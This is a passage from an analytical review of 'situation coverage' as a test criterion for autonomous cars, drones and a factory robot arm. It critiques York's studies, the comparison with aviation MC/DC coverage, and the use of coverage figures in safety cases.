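Even without this noise, the number of failures could not have shown much in the two CARLA studies. On average, SitCov will produce as many failures as a random generator that gives every bin an equal chance, however subtle the faults are. Neither paper mentions this. SitCov starts with all counts at zero and treats all the bins of a factor alike, so before testing begins, each bin is equally likely to come up in, say, the fortieth run. It also chooses each factor separately, so every combination is equally likely too. The weighting only makes one set of runs more like the next.

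It does little for rare combinations either. Suppose a fault always causes a crash when one particular encounter of the 12 occurs at one particular fog level of the six, and never otherwise. One hundred random runs would miss it about 25% of the time. Using all the encounters equally often, and all the fog levels equally often, would only reduce this to about 20%, because SitCov does not track which encounters it has paired with which fog levels. Hawkins and Alexander's method did fill combined cells, so it is the fairer test of the idea.

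A method can also produce many failures while finding few faults. In Tahir and Alexander's random runs, the confidence fault alone added 39 failures. Some failures are not caused by the driving software, such as a crash in Tahir and Alexander's study in which the other vehicle suddenly turned into the car. In *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), driving-system errors caused 83% of 391 failures in Baidu's industrial driving system Apollo and 87% of 416 in Autoware, another industrial system.

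Situation coverage is meant to reveal faults that testers would otherwise miss, so it would be fairer to score methods by the number of distinct faults they find. Some studies have used measures closer to this. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), which repeated an earlier comparison of guided and random testing, scored each method by how many requirements it made the car violate at least once within four hours. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) compared methods partly by the diversity of the collisions they found. The 2024 paper also found that a setting in the original code changed how the random baseline detected collisions, so the choice of baseline needs care too.

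The two methods found the same number of distinct faults in both the 2019 and 2021 studies. Both found all seven faults in the 2019 study, and every fault in the 2021 study clearly raised the number of crashes under both methods. A fault that causes even seven extra crashes per 100 runs has less than a 0.1% chance of causing none in 100 runs. The choice of method can affect the number of faults found only when some faults cause crashes much less often, and none of the three studies included such faults.

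The seeded faults were also mostly of the wrong kind. Hawkins and Alexander argue that many faults in robots take the form "fails to deal with situation X", such as failing to deal with a box junction that the designers never considered. Most of the seeded faults instead weakened a general ability that the car needs almost everywhere, such as seeing road markings or detecting vehicles. The main exceptions were the two overtaking faults, and guided generation had its largest advantage on those. In their 2025 drone study, Proma and colleagues describe the earlier choices of faults as often "unsystematic or ad hoc".

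### The missing test on mature software

Hawkins and Alexander attribute their result to immature software and faults that were easy to find. Random testing already found them all, so guided testing could not do better. They chose easy faults because the car crashed so often without any seeded faults that the effects of subtler ones would have been lost among those crashes. They predict that guided generation will do better on mature, complex software, where testers could seed faults that depend on several properties of a situation or on a particular sequence of events.

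This explanation is plausible but still a conjecture. Proma and Alexander's experiment does not settle it, because the faults were made subtler but the software was still immature. The prediction also depends on the situation space including the properties that trigger the faults. For example, a space consisting only of three distances would not help find a fault that depends on fog.

A study of a related method gives some reason to doubt that using coverage to guide test generation helps find faults. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) compared random testing with two versions of a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly alters earlier tests, on software that makes sequences of decisions. The fuzzers found more faults than random testing in all but one of the tasks. But the version guided by coverage found fewer faults than the version without it, and calculating coverage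 sometimes took longer than running the tests. The coverage measure was not situation coverage, so the result applies only loosely here. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, each method seemed to find some faults that the others missed, which a count of failures would not show.

No one seems to have published a comparison of random generation and generation guided by situation coverage on mature driving software. York's later studies had other aims. Proma and colleagues generated their drone situations at random and used the grid to record coverage. Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, used a grid of 16 situations to estimate a warehouse vehicle's risk of collision. Suitable software is easier to get than it was for Tahir and Alexander, since Apollo and Autoware are open source and other researchers already test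 them in simulation.

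## What a coverage figure is worth in a safety case, and how the idea was received

Developers who want to use a robot among people usually have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Test results are part of the evidence, and the developers have to argue that the tests were adequate. Alexander and colleagues point out that this is already a claim about situation coverage, because it implies that the robot has faced an adequate range of situations, even if nobody has listed them. They conclude that developers can't avoid making this claim and would do better to measure the coverage.

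This is a good argument against leaving the claim vague. A reviewer who sees a list of factors can object that it omits snow, but an assurance that testing was extensive gives them little specific to challenge. It is not evidence that any particular percentage measures what matters, since a developer could choose a few coarse factors, cover every cell and report 100%. The figure would still need a theory to show that each cell is close to uniform. Experiments can expose a criterion's weaknesses, but Alexander and colleagues think it is impractical to use them to show that a criterion is adequate for safety-critical use.

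### The comparison with aviation software

Alexander and colleagues compare situation coverage with modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a code-coverage measure that the aviation standard DO-178C requires for the most critical aircraft software. Suppose a program brakes if there is an obstacle ahead and the vehicle is moving. Under MC/DC, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the obstacle condition false, and one with only the motion condition false.

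They call the explicit rationale for trusting MC/DC in a safety-critical role "extremely flimsy". They cite work by Baker and Habli, who made small changes to software and found weaknesses in test sets that complied with an earlier version of the standard. But they think the requirement is justifiable because MC/DC is only one part of a broader safety effort, and they want situation coverage to play the same role. In their view, several weak claims of different kinds can support a strong one. For example, testing alone cannot support a claim that software fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours, but combined with other evidence it can contribute to much stronger claims.

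The analogy with MC/DC answers the objection that a measure with a weak rationale has no place in a safety case, but it gives no positive reason to include situation coverage. The program determines what MC/DC counts, so two testers should arrive at the same total, whereas the analyst chooses the total for situation coverage. The junction example had 60 cells with four road directions and would have 1,020 with eight, so the same tests could score very differently. DO-178C also specifies much of the other work that accompanies an MC/DC figure, while a developer who reports situation coverage has to explain and defend the context.

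The University of York's *Using simulation*, a guide for people who build robots that work beside humans, states that a lack of accidents in testing is not enough to demonstrate safety, while good coverage also shows that the system has run in a wide variety of conditions. According to the guide, developers should include the range of conditions in the safety case, and document and monitor anything outside it.

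They also have to justify the simulator. A simulator that advances in large time steps can miss a brief collision, and the tester would then wrongly record a safe run. Some hazards, such as an oily part slipping from a robot's grip, involve more physics than a general-purpose simulator models. The guide suggests making the simulated gripper drop its load at random and checking that the robot's speed and direction never turn the part into a dangerous projectile.

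### A robot arm beside a worker

The guide draws on *SASSI*, in which Lesage and Alexander (2021) tried to connect coverage to a safety analysis. They simulated a factory cell where a robot arm carries small metal parts between a worker's bench and a spot welder. In the simulation, they replaced the real cell's walls with a sensor that stops the arm when the worker enters.

Lesage and Alexander began with STPA (Systems Theoretic Process Analysis), a method that identifies hazards and unsafe control actions, which are things the system does, or fails to do, that could lead to a hazard in certain circumstances. They monitored three hazards, including collisions, and two unsafe control actions, including moving the arm while the cell is obstructed. They split each of these into components that are either true or false. For example, "the arm moves too fast near another object" becomes "the arm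 is moving too fast" and "the arm is near another object". MC/DC splits a decision into conditions in much the same way.

Their measure is the proportion of possible combinations of components that occur during testing. If $SC$ is the set of components and testers consider $N$ of them at a time, the coverage of a test campaign $t$ is

$$\text{ComponentCoverage}_N(t)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{s}\bigcup_{c\in t}\text{Occurs}_N(s,c)\right|}{2^N\binom{|SC|}{N}}.$$

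$s$ ranges over all groups of $N$ components, and $c$ ranges over the configurations tested. $\text{Occurs}_N(s,c)$ is the set of true-or-false combinations that group $s$ shows in configuration $c$. Full coverage means seeing every component both true and false when $N=1$, and all four combinations for every pair when $N=2$. This measure is called in-run coverage because it depends on what happens in the simulation.

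Lesage and Alexander compared six search methods, with 1,000 runs each:

- **Random search.**
- **A genetic algorithm**, a kind of evolutionary search, in two versions. One looked for as many safety problems as possible and the other for as few as possible.
- **A quality-diversity algorithm**, which keeps the best example of each kind of outcome, in three versions. One was the standard version, one ran with the arm's safety stop removed, and one used plain true-or-false values instead of graded scores for how close a problem was to occurring.

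All six methods covered 75% of the states of single components and between 54.1% and 55.0% of the combinations of states for pairs. The only method that covered more pairs than random search had the safety stop removed, so it was effectively testing a different system. The cell was also too dangerous for a useful comparison, because every method triggered all five monitored problems and only one found any configuration without a problem.

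None of the methods could have reached 100%, because some combinations are impossible. The worker can't be at both the bench and the welder, or at the welder but outside the cell. The scores also imply a lower maximum, which Lesage and Alexander do not calculate. A component is always either true or false, so a score of 75% means that half of the components never changed state. A pair can show four combinations if both components vary, two if only one varies, and one if neither does. With half the components fixed, no method could score more than about 56% on pairs, so a better search could have found almost nothing more.

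The 55% is hard to use in a safety case because the tests covered nearly everything possible if the fixed components cannot change, but missed a great deal if they can. Lesage and Alexander attribute the shortfall to both gaps in testing and impossible combinations, and propose removing the impossible combinations from the total.

The runs were more useful as a check on the safety analysis. Lesage and Alexander had expected every hazard to come with an unsafe control action, but all six methods produced hazards without one. In some runs, the worker collided with a stationary arm. The analysis had left this out because it did not treat the worker's movements as control actions. None of the monitored control actions concerned the arm's speed, although two of the three hazards did. Lesage and Alexander also reviewed one example of each kind of outcome and found that the arm could reach outside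 the cell and hit the worker. Random search exposed missing control actions too, so the benefit seems to come mostly from simulation and monitoring rather than from the guided searches.

Proma and Alexander later criticised the study because it guided its searches by a measure of safety problems rather than by coverage. They argue it would be hard to claim in a safety case that such a search was thorough, and that this probably applies to any method of searching for the worst failures. This seems right, because a search can find many failures in one small part of the situation space and barely explore the rest. But testers can measure the coverage of tests from any source afterwards, as Lesage and Alexander did, so the criticism is stronger against using the searches alone as evidence than against the coverage measure.

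### A drone in a mine

Proma and colleagues designed SCALOFT, their method for testing a simulated mine drone, with a safety case in mind. It addresses whether the test cases sufficiently cover the range of scenarios in which the system might operate, a question from the guide SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), which includes templates for safety cases. SCALOFT uses the 32-cell grid of five two-valued factors and checks each flight against two general rules. The drone must not collide with anything, and it must slow down when it detects a person within a set distance.

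Proma and colleagues tested the method with three seeded faults. They chose the faults using HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), in which engineers apply guidewords such as "late" or "more" to parts of a system and ask what could go wrong.

| Guideword | Seeded fault | What the drone did |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Detects a person three seconds late | Failed to slow down |
| Unintended | Registers a false collision every 20 seconds | Hit a wall |
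| More | Uses a larger goal threshold in navigation | Went off course and collided before its next waypoint |

SCALOFT detected all three faults. The guidewords are a more systematic way to choose faults than the car studies used, but the experiment provides little evidence about the value of coverage. It had no random baseline or other method for comparison, and at least two of the faults could be found without a varied set of tests. The delayed detection matters only when a person is present, as in half the cells, so five random flights would have a 97% chance of including at least one such case. The false collisions recur every 20 seconds in any situation.

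The coverage percentage is also poorly defined. Proma and colleagues define it as the number of situations tested divided by the number generated, but SCALOFT simulates every situation it generates, so the result would always be 100%. Their description of the log file suggests a more sensible calculation, the number generated divided by the number possible. If a tester flew eight of the 32 possible situations, the first formula would give 100% and the second 25%. They don't report a final percentage for either. If every situation were equally likely, covering all 32 would take about 130 random flights on average.

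Even a correctly calculated 100% would not fully answer the SACE question of whether coverage is sufficient. Proma and colleagues acknowledge that choosing factors does not determine how much testing is enough. They also assume that the drone's components have already been adequately tested, and a safety case would need separate evidence for that.

### Who has taken up the idea

Alexander's group at York has done most of the work that explicitly develops situation coverage, including the three car studies, SASSI and SCALOFT. It also produced an early survey of the field, *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), first presented in 2020. Tahir and Alexander searched for work published up to August 2019 and narrowed 125 articles to 26 that used some form of coverage. Twelve used requirements coverage, eight scenario coverage and six situation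 coverage.

These numbers are weak evidence of adoption. The 26 papers include the 2015 report itself. Twelve did not name a coverage criterion, so the reviewers had to infer one. Some date from before 2015, which shows that the categories describe what researchers did rather than whose ideas they followed. The reviewers also generally scored the papers lower on rigorous evaluation, discussion of limitations and practical applicability than on clarity.

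York papers also describe work by a separate group as situation coverage. *Towards System-Level Testing with Coverage Guarantees for Autonomous Vehicles* (Majzik, Semeráth and colleagues, 2019) was an early proposal, presented in a conference track for new ideas. Proma and colleagues' SCALOFT paper lists it as an example of situation coverage, along with a 2020 paper on generating test scenarios by Babikian, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper.

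The clearest influence was that of Majzik's group on York. In *Situation Coverage Based Safety Analysis of an Autonomous Aerial Drone*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2024) took their research plan from the group's 2019 proposal. Software would turn each simulated scene into a graph of objects and their relations, measure which kinds of graph the tests had covered, and generate new ones. Nine years after the York report, they wrote that autonomous systems still lacked well-defined situation coverage criteria, and they planned to produce a formal definition by mid-2025. SCALOFT, published in 2025, used the simpler grid of 32 cells.

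A clearer case of outside use comes from the University of Bristol, where Franco-Vivo cites the 2015 report and uses situation coverage to compare simulated pedestrians. Pedestrians that moved at random achieved high coverage. But with one pedestrian in each test, only 3.8% of their tests were useful, meaning that the pedestrian got in the car's way while the car could still avoid a collision. The figure was 16% for pedestrians that had learned by trial and error to produce such encounters.

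This contrast is partly due to the set-up. Franco-Vivo ended a test as soon as it became useful, so ineffective pedestrians had more time to generate new situations. A high coverage figure in a safety case could similarly reflect long tests in which little happened.

Engineers in industry have cited the idea too. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) comes from Torc Robotics, a company that develops self-driving trucks. In a single passing sentence, it says that statistical arguments for safety demand more scenarios than anyone can feasibly simulate, and mentions situation coverage and combinatorial testing as "tractable proxies". The paper lists 21 driving behaviours, such as changing lanes and docking at a depot, and combines them with road, traffic and weather conditions to define tests. It leaves a coverage score for these behaviours to future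 work. It also says that it does not describe how Torc validates its products, so it is not evidence that the company uses situation coverage.

### Two related measures from 2026

*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does not cite the York report but addresses one of the same problems, the gap between the situation a tester sets up and what happens in the run. It concerns world models, which are neural networks that generate driving scenes and change them in response to the car. A tester might request a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with only vehicles. Cui and colleagues therefore separately count the conditions requested, the conditions that occurred, and those supported by valid evidence, which excludes duplicates and failures caused by the simulator.

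Of 360 requests to a simulator of this kind, 304 ran fully and 56 only partly. About 97% of the five-second runs were complete, compared with 72% of the 7.5-second runs. These figures seem to measure whether the simulator and driving software finished the run, not whether the requested rain or fog appeared. They still illustrate why a safety case should not count every requested test as completed.

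In another experiment, Cui and colleagues selected 100 events from a pool of 1,219 produced by a conventional traffic simulator. Selecting for coverage alone gave the highest coverage score, 0.243, but 58 of the events were simulator artefacts or otherwise invalid, and only 17 were valid driving failures. Random selection gave similar results, with 55 and 15. A score that combined coverage with risk, realism and validity selected 99 valid failures, while coverage fell slightly, to 0.229. It selected no artefacts, as expected, because it penalised events already labelled as artefacts. The result for coverage alone is a warning that a high coverage score can rest mostly on events that are not valid evidence about the car.

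Cui and colleagues also propose that testers stop when new runs add little valid coverage and few new kinds of failure, and when the estimated failure rate is precise enough. This rule doesn't require 100% coverage, which may be impossible, but testers still have to choose the thresholds.

A graph-based measure addresses a different weakness, the analyst's freedom to choose what counts. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) represent each traffic scene as a graph that links road users by relations such as following or driving in opposite directions. They look for 18 common patterns in about 17,000 real scenes and 2,050 scenes simulated in CARLA. Their survey of existing approaches does not mention situation coverage.

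The patterns covered 62% of the road users overall. This figure gives some indication of how much the analyst's list leaves out, which a percentage of cells filled does not. The comparison also revealed gaps in the simulated traffic. A "cut-out" at an intersection, where a vehicle leaves the lane and exposes another one ahead, appeared in 8.2% of real scenes but only 0.3% of simulated ones. Even where the simulation included a pattern, it sometimes lacked speeds common in real traffic.

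A developer could use this kind of comparison in a safety case to support the choice of cells. It works best for fairly common situations, because recorded traffic leaves out situations too rare for the recording vehicles to have met.
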